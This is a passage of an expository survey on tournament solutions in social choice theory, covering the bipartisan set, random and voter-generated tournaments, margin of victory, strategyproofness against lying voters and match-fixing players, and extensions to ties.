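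### The most discriminating solution

For any number of alternatives, no stable solution has a smaller average choice set than the bipartisan set. Some have an equally small average, such as the rule that reverses every result in the tournament and then takes the bipartisan set. This rule chooses only the Condorcet loser whenever there is one.

Brandt and colleagues proved that only the bipartisan set remains if we add three standard conditions. Monotonicity requires that a chosen alternative stays chosen when one of its results improves. Regularity requires the solution to choose every alternative if all of them have the same score. Composition-consistency requires that if we replace alternatives by groups whose members all have the same results against every outsider, the solution chooses the best members of the best groups.

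Suppose that S satisfies all of these and picks half of the alternatives on average. Because S is stable, it picks each alternative from at least one of T and Tᵃ. If it ever picked an alternative from both, it would pick more than half on average, so it also satisfies the "out" half. The proof first considers a tournament in which the bipartisan set leaves out only one alternative, a.

1. The equilibrium probabilities are odd numbers divided by a common denominator N. Replace each alternative that has probability n/N by n copies arranged in a circle, so that each beats half of the other copies. The N copies now all have the same score among themselves, and a loses to more than half of them.
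2. Improve a's results until it loses to just one more than it beats. If S rejects a even then, monotonicity implies that it also rejected a before.
3. Add an alternative b that has the opposite results to a against all the others and loses to a. Every alternative now has the same score, so by regularity S picks them all, including b.
4. Reverse b's results. By the "out" half, S now rejects b. At this point b has the same results as a against the others, and it beats a.
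5. If S picked a here, it would still pick a after we let a beat b, by monotonicity. But a would then be in exactly the position in which S has just rejected b. So S rejects a.
6. Remove b, which S rejects, and the strong superset property implies that S still rejects a. If we also remove a, regularity makes S pick all N copies, and so by composition-consistency S leaves out only a from the original tournament.

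For a general tournament, let B be its bipartisan set. For any alternative y outside B, the bipartisan set of B ∪ {y} leaves out only y, so S also picks exactly B from B ∪ {y}. By γ̂, S picks B from the whole tournament. So S never picks anything outside the bipartisan set, and since the sets the two rules choose have the same average size, the rules are the same.

It is unclear whether the theorem needs both regularity and composition-consistency. In a computer search of tournaments with up to seven alternatives, the bipartisan set was the only stable and monotonic solution with local reversal symmetry. The theorem strongly supports the bipartisan set if the goal is a small stable choice, but it measures size as an average over all tournaments, most of which may never occur in practice.

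### Stronger and weaker alternatives

Sports teams differ in strength, so coin tosses are a poor model of a league. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, let each comparison have its own probability, as long as the results are independent and each side's chance of winning is at least some number p.

In this model, upsets must be rare before a solution can exclude anything. With m alternatives and a minimum upset probability of p, the top cycle still contains everything with probability tending to 1 if p shrinks more slowly than 1/m. The threshold for the uncovered set is much higher. A given third alternative provides a two-step route from x to y with probability at least p², so all the routes fail with probability at most (1 − p²)^(m−2). If p is c·√(ln m / m), this bound is about 1/m^(c²). Its sum over fewer than m² pairs tends to zero when c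 is above √2, so the uncovered set then contains everything with probability tending to 1. If the alternatives are ordered by strength and every upset has probability at most 0.6·√(ln m / m), the uncovered set almost surely leaves something out.

With 1,000 alternatives, these two limits are about 12% and 5%. The corresponding scale for the top cycle is 1/m, or 0.1%. The uncovered set therefore narrows the choice over a wide range of upset rates at which the top cycle doesn't. This difference doesn't appear in the coin-toss model.

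If the weaker alternative wins each comparison independently with the same probability p, the strongest of m alternatives is the Condorcet winner with probability (1 − p)^(m−1). One of the others could also win all its comparisons, which raises the total chance of a Condorcet winner slightly. When p is 10%, there is a Condorcet winner 44% of the time with ten alternatives and only 5% of the time with thirty. If p is c/m, the chance approaches e^(−c) as m grows. With c = 1 this is about 37%, even though the average alternative is involved in only about one upset.

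Saile and Suksompong tested these results on 10,000 random tournaments for each size and probability. They also tested a model in which the stronger side's chance of winning grows with the gap in strength, from just over one half for alternatives adjacent in strength to 1 − p for the strongest against the weakest. Even when the strongest was certain to beat the weakest, the top cycle and the uncovered set came to include every alternative as the tournaments grew, because each alternative has many rivals of nearly equal strength and those matches are close to coin tosses.

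### Tournaments made by voters

Pairwise results that come from voters are not independent. Each ballot is a ranking, so a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and some of this transitivity carries over to the majority preferences.

When three voters rank three alternatives, and each of the six rankings is equally likely for each voter, there is a Condorcet winner 94.4% of the time, compared with 75% if a coin toss decided each pairwise majority. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle, such as x beats y, y beats z, z beats x. Each of these three results needs at least two votes, or six in total. No ranking agrees with more than two of them, so every voter must agree with exactly two, and each must disagree with a different one. This fixes the three ballots up to the order of the voters, which gives six possibilities for this cycle and six for the opposite one, or 12 of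 the 216 combinations. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards 91.2% as the number of voters grows, as Georges-Théodule Guilbaud showed in a calculation published in 1952.

Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, set the limit theorems against simulated and real preferences. Seedig describes the experiments in detail. Each simulated electorate had 51 voters and up to 30 alternatives, and the averages come from 100 runs for each setting. The models included:

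- impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely for every voter;
- an urn model, in which voters draw rankings from an urn and each draw adds ten more copies of the ranking drawn, so that later voters tend to agree with earlier ones;
- the Mallows model, in which rankings close to one "true" ranking are more likely;
- a spatial model, which places voters and alternatives in a plane.

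For comparison, the experiments also included coin-toss tournaments and a noise model in which voters compare each pair separately, so their choices may not form a consistent ranking.

With at least ten alternatives and voters with consistent rankings, every solution except the top cycle discarded at least 75% of the alternatives on average, even under impartial culture, where voters' rankings are random and independent. The top cycle discarded hardly more than COND, the rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and all alternatives otherwise. The Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions picked the smallest sets, and the Markov solution almost always picked a single alternative. The minimal covering set was usually smaller than the Banks set.

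Many of the simulated tournaments had a Condorcet winner, so the choice sets varied greatly in size, and a small value for one of these averages partly reflects how often a single alternative was chosen. The simulations also stop at 30 alternatives, while the theorems concern the limit as the number of alternatives grows. Colin Bell proved in 1981 that the top cycle still almost surely contains every alternative when many voters have random rankings. Fey conjectured that the same is true of the uncovered set and the Banks set, and the simulations neither confirm nor refute this.

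The real data are even more orderly. At the time of the study, PrefLib, a public library of preference data, yielded 354 tournaments, of which 345 (97.5%) had a Condorcet winner. In the other nine, the uncovered set had at most four members, although the largest of these tournaments had 242 alternatives. PrefLib is not a random sample of group decisions, so the 97.5% does not estimate how often committees or electorates have a Condorcet winner. But it does show that the coin-toss model is a poor guide to how large choice sets are in practice, and Seedig concludes that the choice among solutions other than the top cycle should depend on their axiomatic properties instead of the size of their choice sets.

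### Ranking the alternatives inside a large choice set

When a choice set is large, we can measure how securely each member belongs to it, as Markus Brill, Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin and Warut Suksompong do in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*. For a given solution, the margin of victory of a chosen alternative is the smallest number of results we must reverse to remove it from the choice set. For an alternative that was not chosen, it is the negative of the smallest number we must reverse to bring it in.

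In the five-alternative example the margins are:

| Solution | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncovered set | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If we reverse d's victory over a, then a becomes the Condorcet winner and both choice sets contain only a, so no other alternative has a margin above 1. No single reversal removes a, but reversing b's losses to a and e does, because b then becomes the Condorcet winner. Reversing e's loss to a puts e in the uncovered set.

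For the top cycle, an alternative with a higher Copeland score never has a lower margin, and alternatives with equal scores have equal margins. The margins for the uncovered set and the Banks set do not always follow the scores in this way. In one tournament with seven alternatives, each alternative beats three others, but the margins for the uncovered set include both 1 and 2. These margins therefore provide information that the number of victories does not.

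In large coin-toss tournaments, with a probability that tends to 1, the margin of every x in the top cycle is the number of x's victories or the number of its strongest rival's defeats, whichever is smaller. Reversing all of x's victories removes it from the top cycle by making it a Condorcet loser, and reversing all of the rival's defeats removes x by making the rival a Condorcet winner.

Together with Malinovsky and Moon's theorem, this implies that the highest margin almost always belongs to one alternative, the Copeland winner. Suppose w alone has the highest score and loses to δ alternatives. Every other alternative has a margin of at most δ, because reversing those δ losses makes w the Condorcet winner. The margin of w is greater than δ, because w has more than δ victories and every other alternative has more than δ defeats. Ranking the members of the top cycle by margin therefore selects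 the same alternative as counting victories, even though the top cycle contains every alternative.

Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong also ran simulations with six random models similar to those of Brandt and Seedig. They generated 100 tournaments per model at each size from 5 to 30 alternatives, with 51 voters in the models that used voters. For the top cycle, a single alternative had the highest margin in about 73% of the tournaments. In the rest, many alternatives usually shared the highest margin, so on average slightly less than half of the top cycle remained.

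For the uncovered set, about two alternatives shared the highest margin in the coin-toss and noise models, and about 1.4 in the impartial culture, urn and Mallows models. These numbers stayed roughly constant as the tournaments grew and were almost as small as for Copeland's rule. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* suggests a new tournament solution that selects the members of the uncovered set with the highest margin, and it would be quick to compute. It is Condorcet-consistent because it refines the uncovered set, but it violates the converse condition. In the five-alternative example, it picks only a, although a loses to d.

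## Does the Condorcet winner still win when voters or players act strategically?

A tournament solution uses only the majorities that voters report, so one voter who lies about a ranking can sometimes make the Condorcet winner lose. Voters can gain from such lies under Copeland's rule, Slater's rule and the Markov solution. They can't under the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set or the bipartisan set, provided they are cautious about how a tie among several winners will be broken. In sport, players can also lose matches on purpose, and every lottery rule that always chooses an unbeaten player can give some pair a reason to fix their match.

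Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule has three or more possible winners, always elects exactly one alternative, and never lets a voter gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship. Tournament solutions return sets, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. To tell whether a voter gains by lying, we first need to define when a voter prefers one set of winners to another.

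### When is one set of winners better than another?

Jerry Kelly proposed a cautious way to compare sets of alternatives in 1977. Under his definition, a voter prefers a set X to a different set Y if everything in X is at least as good for that voter as everything in Y. A voter with the ranking a, b, c prefers {a} to {a, b}, and {a, b} to {b, c}. But this voter can't compare {b} with {a, c}, or {a, b} with {a, b, c}. With strict rankings, two different sets that a voter can compare share at most one alternative.

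Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, explain Kelly's comparison through lotteries. A set X is better than a set Y if every lottery that gives each member of X a chance is better for the voter than every such lottery on Y, however strongly the voter feels about each alternative. A voter who compares sets this way therefore lies only if the lie helps no matter how the group breaks ties.

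A rule is Kelly-strategyproof if no voter can obtain a better set, in this sense, by misreporting a ranking. This is a weak requirement, yet most familiar voting rules fail it. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, by Brandt and Lederer, gives an example with five voters. Two rank the alternatives a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them b, c, a. Under plurality, a and c tie with two first places each. If the last voter reports c, b, a instead, c wins alone, and this voter prefers c to a. The same misreport also helps this voter under Borda's rule, where a would otherwise beat c by 6 points to 5 but now ties with c.

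### Why a lone winner invites lying

Every Condorcet-consistent tournament solution that picks a single alternative from some tournament without a Condorcet winner is Kelly-manipulable. The five-alternative example shows how. Suppose that these are the true rankings:

| Voter | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, b, c, e | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | c, e, b, d, a | c, e, b, d, a |
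| 3 | d, a, e, b, c | d, a, e, b, c |

If everyone votes honestly, d beats each rival by two votes to one, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it. If voter 1 instead reports d below b and c, d loses to both, and the reported rankings produce the five-alternative example. The Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions then pick only a, voter 1's favourite.

The general proof follows the same plan. Suppose a rule picks only x from a tournament T, although y beats x. Some alternative must beat y, since otherwise y would be the Condorcet winner.

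1. Use McGarvey's construction to find voters whose majorities agree with T, but leave out the pairs formed by y and its dominators. Those comparisons are ties, and two votes decide each of the others.
2. Add one voter who ranks x first, y second and the rest below. This vote breaks all the ties in favour of y and can't overturn a lead of two, so y is the Condorcet winner and the rule elects it.
3. If the added voter puts y last instead, the ties go the other way. The majorities now form T, and the rule elects x, this voter's favourite.

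Both outcomes are single alternatives, so the proof doesn't depend on how voters compare larger sets.

### Rules that pass Kelly's test

The bipartisan set chooses a, b and d from the five-alternative example. Under that rule, voter 1's lie changes the result from {d} to {a, b, d}. Voter 1 likes b less than d, so a voter using Kelly's comparison won't tell this lie.

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein state the theorem that every monotonic and stable tournament solution is Kelly-strategyproof. Brandt (2010) proves it in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*. Set-monotonicity means that the choice set stays the same when a voter moves an unchosen alternative down the ballot.

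A monotonic solution S with the strong superset property is always set-monotonic. Suppose that S doesn't choose y from T, and that a voter's change turns y's victory over some x into a defeat, which gives T′. If S chose y from T′, then by monotonicity it would still choose y after we restored the victory, which contradicts our assumption about T. So S doesn't choose y from either tournament, and by the strong superset property we can remove y from both without changing either choice. The remaining tournaments are identical, so S chooses the same set from T and T′.

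To see why set-monotonicity rules out profitable lies, suppose that a voter's true ballot leads to the choice set X and a false ballot leads to Y, which the voter prefers. Let w be the voter's least favourite member of Y. By Kelly's definition, nothing in X ranks above w on the true ballot. A third ballot starts with w and everything the voter truly ranks above it, in the order of the false ballot, followed by all the other alternatives in the order of the true ballot.

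1. To get from the true ballot to the third, we only move down alternatives that the voter truly ranks above w. X contains none of them, so the choice is still X.
2. To get from the false ballot to the third, we only move down alternatives that the voter truly ranks below w. Y contains none of them, so the choice is still Y.

One ballot can't lead to two different choice sets, so no such lie exists. The argument also works for groups of voters who lie together.

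The theorem covers the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The uncovered set violates the strong superset property, but it is still Kelly-strategyproof because it is Condorcet-consistent and always contains the bipartisan set. If a voter could get a preferred uncovered set by misreporting, they would also prefer the new bipartisan set to the original one, which is impossible because the bipartisan set is Kelly-strategyproof. The only exception would be if both bipartisan sets consisted of the same single alternative. That alternative would then be the Condorcet winner before and after the misreport, so the two uncovered sets would be equal.

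The minimal extending set and the tournament equilibrium set are both Kelly-manipulable. Brandt and Grundbacher list as an open problem whether the Banks set is too. Brandt's theorem doesn't apply to the Banks set because it violates the strong superset property. The Banks set also can't inherit Kelly-strategyproofness from the bipartisan set, because the two can be disjoint.

Kelly-strategyproofness alone does little to recommend a rule, since a rule can satisfy it by choosing large sets. If every choice set contained more than half of the alternatives plus one, any two choice sets would share at least two alternatives, and no voter could compare the two sets.

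The positive results also need strict rankings. Take nine voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | b and c equal, then a |
| 3 and 4 | a and c equal, then b |
| 5 and 6 | a and b equal, then c |
| 7 | c, a, b |
| 8 | a, b, c |
| 9 | b, c, a |

A rule must choose at least one of the three alternatives, and their positions are symmetric, so suppose that its choice includes b. If voters 3 and 4 both report a, c, b, then a beats b by four votes to three and c by five to four, and a Condorcet-consistent rule elects a alone. If b drops out when only voter 3 lies, voter 3 gains. Otherwise voter 4 gains by lying too, because that removes b. Brandt extends this example to any larger number of alternatives, so every Condorcet-consistent rule is Kelly-manipulable when voters may be indifferent. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer show that giving up Condorcet consistency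 doesn't help much. Any Kelly-strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win alone includes a Condorcet loser in its choice for some electorate.

### Does a true Condorcet winner survive?

A group may accept some manipulation as long as lying doesn't stop a Condorcet winner from being elected. Botan and Endriss (2021) study this weaker requirement in *Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation*. They call a Condorcet-consistent rule robust if no voter can gain by lying when the true rankings have a Condorcet winner.

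Their impossibility theorem uses a mild condition called weak resoluteness. A rule is weakly resolute if it picks a single alternative for at least one electorate without a Condorcet winner, and so violates the converse condition. They prove that a Condorcet-consistent tournament solution is weakly resolute exactly when, for every reasonable way of comparing sets, it is not robust. One direction is the proof above, in which the outcome changes from {y} to {x}. For the other, suppose that a rule is not weakly resolute and that voters can only compare single alternatives. A lie then helps only if it makes some y the Condorcet winner instead of x. But a voter can make y beat x only by falsely ranking y above x, so this voter prefers x and does not gain.

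Robustness therefore depends on how voters compare a guaranteed winner with a larger set. Botan and Endriss obtain positive results for pessimistic voters, who never prefer a new set if it contains something worse than everything in the old one. The Banks set is robust for such voters. This follows from facts in earlier sections. Let x be the Condorcet winner under the true rankings, and suppose that a lie makes some alternatives beat x. The liar's true ranking must place x above each of them. The Banks set always contains an alternative that beats x if there is one, so the new choice set contains something the liar likes less than x.

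The uncovered set protects the Condorcet winner for the same reason. Copeland's rule doesn't, because it can pick an alternative that x still beats, as it picks a over d in the example. Botan and Endriss prove that the minimal extending set is also robust for pessimistic voters, and that its Condorcet-consistent coarsenings inherit this robustness. The minimal extending set therefore protects Condorcet winners, even though voters can manipulate it in other cases.

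No tournament solution is resistant to strategic voting by every kind of voter. Suppose three voters have the rankings b, a, c; a, b, c; and c, a, b. The Condorcet winner is a. If the first voter reports b, c, a instead, the majorities form a cycle and every tournament solution picks all three alternatives. If that voter cares a great deal about b and sees little difference between a and c, they would prefer a random draw from {a, b, c} to getting a for certain.

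### A finer comparison singles out the top cycle

Peter Fishburn's method lets voters compare more sets. A voter prefers X to Y if everything in X but not in Y is better than all of Y, and everything in Y but not in X is worse than all of X. A voter with the ranking a, b, c now prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}. This method suits voters who expect a chairperson to break ties by a ranking that they don't know, since no such ranking gives this voter a worse result from {a, b} than from {a, b, c}.

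Few rules withstand voters who reason in this way. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved with the help of a computer that the uncovered set and all its refinements are manipulable in Fishburn's sense. The top cycle is not, and Brandt and Lederer show that it is nearly alone. They consider rules that depend only on the majority margins and give the same result when we copy every ballot equally often. Among these, the top cycle is the only Fishburn-strategyproof rule that can return every non-empty set of alternatives for some electorate. (Two alternatives can form the top cycle if the vote between them is tied.)

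In another version of the theorem, the rule must treat alternatives alike and be able to elect each one alone, but it need not be able to return every set. Every Fishburn-strategyproof rule of this kind returns a dominant set. A dominant set contains the Condorcet winner if there is one, because no alternative outside the set beats any of its members. Strategyproof rules of this kind therefore include the Condorcet winner, even though the theorem does not assume this.

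Brandt and Lederer accept that the top cycle can contain an alternative that every voter ranks below another, because most real elections have a Condorcet winner. They also note that a group can discard such alternatives and then take the top cycle of the rest. This rule is also Fishburn-strategyproof, but it needs the ballots, not just the margins.

### How much can a strategyproof lottery guarantee?

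For rules that return a lottery, the usual standard is stricter than Kelly's. A lottery rule is strategyproof if honesty gives a voter at least as much expected utility as any lie, for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking. No Condorcet-consistent lottery rule for three voters and three alternatives meets this standard. In a three-way cycle, the rule must give some alternative a positive chance of winning. The voter who ranks that alternative first could have created the cycle by lying when the honest rankings had a different alternative as Condorcet winner, as in the last example. The lie increases the voter's expected utility if the voter values the favourite enough.

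Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) prove in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, with m alternatives and at least three voters, the highest probability a strategyproof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner is 2/m. That is 40% with five alternatives and 20% with ten, only twice the probability under a uniform random draw.

The randomized Copeland rule attains the bound. It draws two alternatives at random and elects the one that a majority prefers, with a coin toss for ties. Voters have no reason to lie when choosing between two alternatives, and a Condorcet winner wins whenever the draw includes it, which happens with probability 2/m. For m ≥ 3, this is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike and attains the bound.

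To prove that no strategyproof rule does better, we only need to consider those that treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, because averaging a strategyproof rule over all renamings of voters and alternatives preserves its guarantee. Salvador Barberà showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a mixture of two types.

- One type adds up contributions from pairwise comparisons. Each of the m − 1 comparisons can contribute at most 2/(m(m − 1)) to the probability of x, so x never gets more than 2/m.
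- The other type gives x a probability that depends only on its positions on the ballots. There are ballots on which about half of the alternatives could each become the Condorcet winner if we rearranged the others around it. The rule must give each of these candidates the guaranteed probability, so the guarantee can't exceed 2/m.

Guaranteeing the Condorcet winner a chance also gives bad alternatives a chance. With five alternatives, the randomized Copeland rule can give 30% to one that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. Random dictatorship never elects such an alternative, but it also never elects a Condorcet winner that nobody ranks first. These two rules are the extremes of a trade-off. With m ≥ 4 alternatives and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability α must sometimes give at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1) to an alternative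 that every voter ranks below the same other one.

### Voting in stages

Committees often vote on alternatives one after another. Under the amendment procedure, for example, the group compares the first two alternatives, then the winner with the third, and so on. Suppose voters know one another's preferences and look ahead. At the last vote only two alternatives remain, so everyone votes for the one they prefer. At the vote before, everyone can predict which alternative will finally win after each outcome, so they vote for the outcome whose final winner they prefer. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first.

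A Condorcet winner x always wins such a procedure. At any vote where x is one of the two predicted results, a majority votes for the option that leads to x, so x remains the predicted result all the way back to the first vote. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report that the possible results of the amendment procedure, over all orders of the alternatives, form the Banks set. If the group instead accepts or rejects the alternatives one at a time, the possible results form the top cycle. No procedure of this kind gives exactly the Copeland or the Markov set. The drawback is that voters must know everyone's preferences, whereas Kelly's comparison suits voters who know nothing about how a tie will be broken.

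### Players who fix their match

In sport the results are public, and the players can manipulate them. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs who had tried to lose group matches to get easier opponents later. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany's narrow win over Austria let both teams advance and eliminated Algeria.

If a rule picks the winner by a lottery that depends on the match results, and always picks an unbeaten player when there is one, two players can sometimes raise their joint chance of winning by at least 1/3 by fixing their match. Let A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Any two of these players can make one of them unbeaten by reversing the result of their match. If C lets A win, for example, A has beaten both others. The three players' chances add up to 1, so the joint chances of the three pairs add up to 2, and some pair has a joint chance of at most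 2/3. That pair can raise its chance to 1 by fixing its match. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) gives this proof. It also works with more players if A, B and C beat everyone else.

They also prove that a knockout with a random draw attains this bound, so no pair gains more than 1/3. Suppose j beats i but considers losing on purpose. This can help the pair only in a draw where the two meet and j would later lose to someone. Let k be the last player on j's path to the title who can beat j. If we swap the part of the draw that contains i with the part that contains k, j loses to k before meeting i. If we instead swap j's part with k's, and make some smaller swaps so that the change is reversible, j would win the title whenever j meets i. Losing on purpose doesn't help in either new draw. Each draw where it helps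 therefore corresponds to two where it doesn't, and no two such draws share a counterpart, so losing on purpose helps in at most a third of all draws.

Once the draw is public, a pair may be able to raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1, so Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing the draw as late as possible.

Counting victories is much worse. If n players all have the same number of victories, some pair has a joint chance of at most 2/n, but reversing the result of their match makes one of them the sole Copeland winner. A random draw from the top cycle can be just as bad. Suppose that one player beats everyone except the weakest, who loses to everyone else. The top cycle contains all n players, so one of these two wins with probability 2/n, but if the weakest player concedes their match, the other is unbeaten and certain to win. The top cycle resists lying voters because a voter can't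 be sure which member of a larger choice set will win, but this uncertainty doesn't deter two players who care only about their joint chance of the title.

Other rules also attain 1/3, including Randomized King of the Hill. It draws a player at random, removes that player and everyone the player beats, and repeats until only an unbeaten player is left. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) proves that its possible winners are exactly the members of the Banks set. The draws build a chain from the bottom up, with the champion at the top.

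Larger groups can gain more. For groups of up to k players, Schneider and colleagues prove that some group can always gain at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 2/5 for three players and approaches 1/2 as k grows. According to *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026), the best known rule for groups of three limits the gain to 1/2.

Ding and colleagues also measure a pair's gain as a ratio. In the three-cycle, some pair can raise its joint chance of winning by a factor of at least 3/2, from 2/3 to 1. In the random knockout this factor has no upper limit, because a pair with no chance of winning can sometimes create one. Ding and colleagues prove that the factor never exceeds 3/2 in Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly draws two surviving players and eliminates the loser of their match.

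They also consider players who are partly selfish and fix a match only if the pair's gain is more than λ times what the loser gives up. In the three-cycle with equal chances, the loser gives up 1/3 and the pair gains 1/3. No rule that always chooses an unbeaten player can deter all pairs with λ below 1. Ding and colleagues construct a rule that deters every pair with λ of at least 2, where the best earlier rule required λ of at least 11. It is not known whether any rule can do this for λ = 1.

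## What changes when two alternatives can tie?

With an even number of voters, a majority comparison can end in a tie, so an alternative can go unbeaten without beating every other one. Condorcet consistency can then mean several different requirements, depending on whether such an alternative counts as a Condorcet winner. Most extensions of the classical solutions still elect an alternative alone if it beats all the others. They also elect every unbeaten alternative, sometimes along with beaten ones.

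Ties are common in small groups. If each voter is equally likely to prefer x or y, four voters tie 37.5% of the time and a hundred voters tie about 8% of the time. An odd number of voters can also tie if some of them are indifferent.

A weak tournament is a finite set of alternatives in which, for every two, either one beats the other or they tie.

### Strict and weak Condorcet winners

A strict Condorcet winner beats every other alternative, while a weak Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other alternative. A strict winner is the only weak winner, because all the others lose to it. When there is no strict winner, there can be several weak ones, and any two of them tie with each other. For example, if there are two voters, one ranking x, y, z and the other y, x, z, then x and y tie and both beat z, so x and y are both weak winners.

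A weak Condorcet loser is an alternative that loses to or ties with every other. One alternative can be a weak winner and a weak loser at once. If half the voters have one ranking and the other half have its reverse, every comparison ties, and every alternative is both. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, consider this a serious flaw in the weak notions, and they show that it doesn't require every comparison to tie:

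| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | x, z, w, y |
| 4 | z, w, y, x |
| 5 and 6 | w, y, z, x |

Here x ties with each of the others by three votes to three, while y beats z, z beats w, and w beats y, each by four to two. x is the only weak winner and the only weak loser, so no rule can always elect a weak winner when one exists and also never elect a weak loser.

A defender of weak winners can reply that the ban on weak losers is at fault. No rule can satisfy that ban, even on its own, because the ban excludes every alternative when all comparisons tie. The main argument for Condorcet's principle still favours x, since no majority prefers any other alternative to x, while each of y, z and w loses to some alternative by a majority. The objection does show that being unbeaten is weaker support than it sounds, because no majority prefers x to any other alternative either.

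### Four versions of consistency

Dutta and Laslier require only that a rule elect a strict winner alone. Peris and Subiza (1999), in *Condorcet choice correspondences for weak tournaments*, use the same condition. Peter Fishburn formulated three stronger or different conditions in the 1970s, all about weak winners:

- The inclusive Condorcet principle requires a rule to choose every weak winner.
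- The exclusive Condorcet principle requires a rule to choose only weak winners whenever there are any.
- The strict Condorcet principle combines the two, so the rule must choose exactly the set of weak winners whenever there are any.

Yonta Mekuko and colleagues define Condorcet consistency as the strict principle, so the term can mean different things in different papers.

The exclusive principle implies that a strict winner wins alone, but the inclusive principle does not, since TRIV, which picks every alternative, satisfies it. Without ties, weak and strict winners are the same. The inclusive principle then becomes Condorcet-inclusiveness, and the other conditions all become Condorcet consistency.

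### Requiring at least one victory

Barberà and Bossert propose a compromise between strict and weak winners. An intermediate Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other alternative and beats at least one. Equivalently, it is a weak winner that is not a weak loser.

Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives z, x, y and another ranks them x, y, z. Then x beats y, and z ties with both. The strict principle elects x and z, but only x is an intermediate winner.

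An intermediate winner exists unless every comparison ties or some alternatives form a cycle in which each beats the next. To prove this, start with any alternative that beats another. If nothing beats it, it is an intermediate winner. Otherwise, move to an alternative that beats it, which therefore also beats another alternative, and repeat. If we never reach an unbeaten alternative, we eventually return to one we have already visited, which gives a cycle.

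Counting victories makes the result depend on alternatives that have no chance of winning. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives x, z, y and another ranks them y, x, z. Then x beats z, and y ties with both, so x is the only intermediate winner. If both voters rank a new alternative w last, y beats w and also becomes an intermediate winner.

Barberà and Bossert avoid this by keeping only the intermediate winners with the most victories. Adding w gives every other alternative one more victory, so it no longer affects which of them are chosen. But an alternative can now be dropped even though none of its own results have changed. With the rankings x, z, y, w and y, w, x, z, the winners are x and y, with one victory each. If the first voter moves y above z, y has two victories and x is no longer chosen. Barberà and Bossert see no obvious reason to prefer one version to the other.

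### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

Suppose a ties with b, a beats c, and c beats b. This happens with four voters if two rank a > c > b, one ranks b > a > c, and one ranks c > b > a. The only weak winner is a, because b loses to c and c loses to a.

When ties are possible, the smallest dominant set is called the Smith set. A set is dominant if each of its members beats every alternative outside it. In the triple, the Smith set contains all three alternatives. The sets {a} and {a, c} are not dominant, because a only ties with b. No other proper subset is dominant, because b beats nothing and c loses to a.

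The Schwartz set, named after Thomas Schwartz, uses a weaker test. A non-empty set is closed if no alternative outside it beats a member. The Schwartz set is the union of the minimal closed sets, those that contain no smaller closed set. In the triple, {a} is closed. Any closed set that contains b must also contain c, and any that contains c must also contain a, so {a} is the only minimal closed set and is therefore the Schwartz set.

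Without ties, the Smith set and the Schwartz set both equal the top cycle. With ties, the Schwartz set is always a subset of the Smith set. If there is a strict winner x, both sets contain only x, because {x} is dominant and every closed set must contain x. Both sets also contain every weak winner. No alternative beats a weak winner, so the Smith set cannot leave one out, and the Schwartz set includes each one because a weak winner on its own is always a minimal closed set.

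The Smith set violates the exclusive principle in the triple. The Schwartz set violates it in the six-voter example, where {x} and {y, z, w} are both minimal closed sets, so the rule returns all four alternatives.

### Breaking the ties in every way

We could extend any tournament solution by picking every alternative as soon as there is a tie. But if x beats y and z, and y ties with z, this would elect all three, although x is a strict winner. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Extending Tournament Solutions* (2014), propose a better general method. An orientation of a weak tournament W is a tournament that we get by choosing a winner for each tie and keeping all the other results. The conservative extension [S] of a solution S picks everything that S picks from at least one orientation:

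[S](W) = the union of S(T) over all orientations T of W.

Suppose a and d tie in the five-alternative example, with the other nine results unchanged. The tie has two orientations, one in which d beats a, as in the original example, and one in which a beats d. Every Condorcet-consistent solution picks only a when a beats d. The conservative extension of the uncovered set therefore picks a, b, c and d, as the uncovered set does in the original example, and the conservative extension of Copeland's rule picks only a.

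If S is Condorcet-consistent, [S] elects a strict winner alone and includes every weak winner. A strict winner x has no ties, so it beats every other alternative in every orientation. S picks only x each time, and so does [S]. If x is only a weak winner, some orientation breaks all its ties in its favour. In that orientation x beats every other alternative, so S picks it and [S] includes it.

But [S] never satisfies the exclusive principle. In the triple, breaking the tie in favour of b creates a cycle, and every tournament solution picks all three alternatives. The conservative extension of any solution therefore picks a, b and c, although a is the only weak winner.

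The converse condition, that an alternative chosen alone must be a Condorcet winner, also carries over. If S satisfies it, then any alternative that [S] chooses alone is a strict Condorcet winner. To see this, suppose [S] picks only x. Then S picks only x from every orientation, so x beats every other alternative however we break the ties. Therefore x has no ties and is a strict Condorcet winner.

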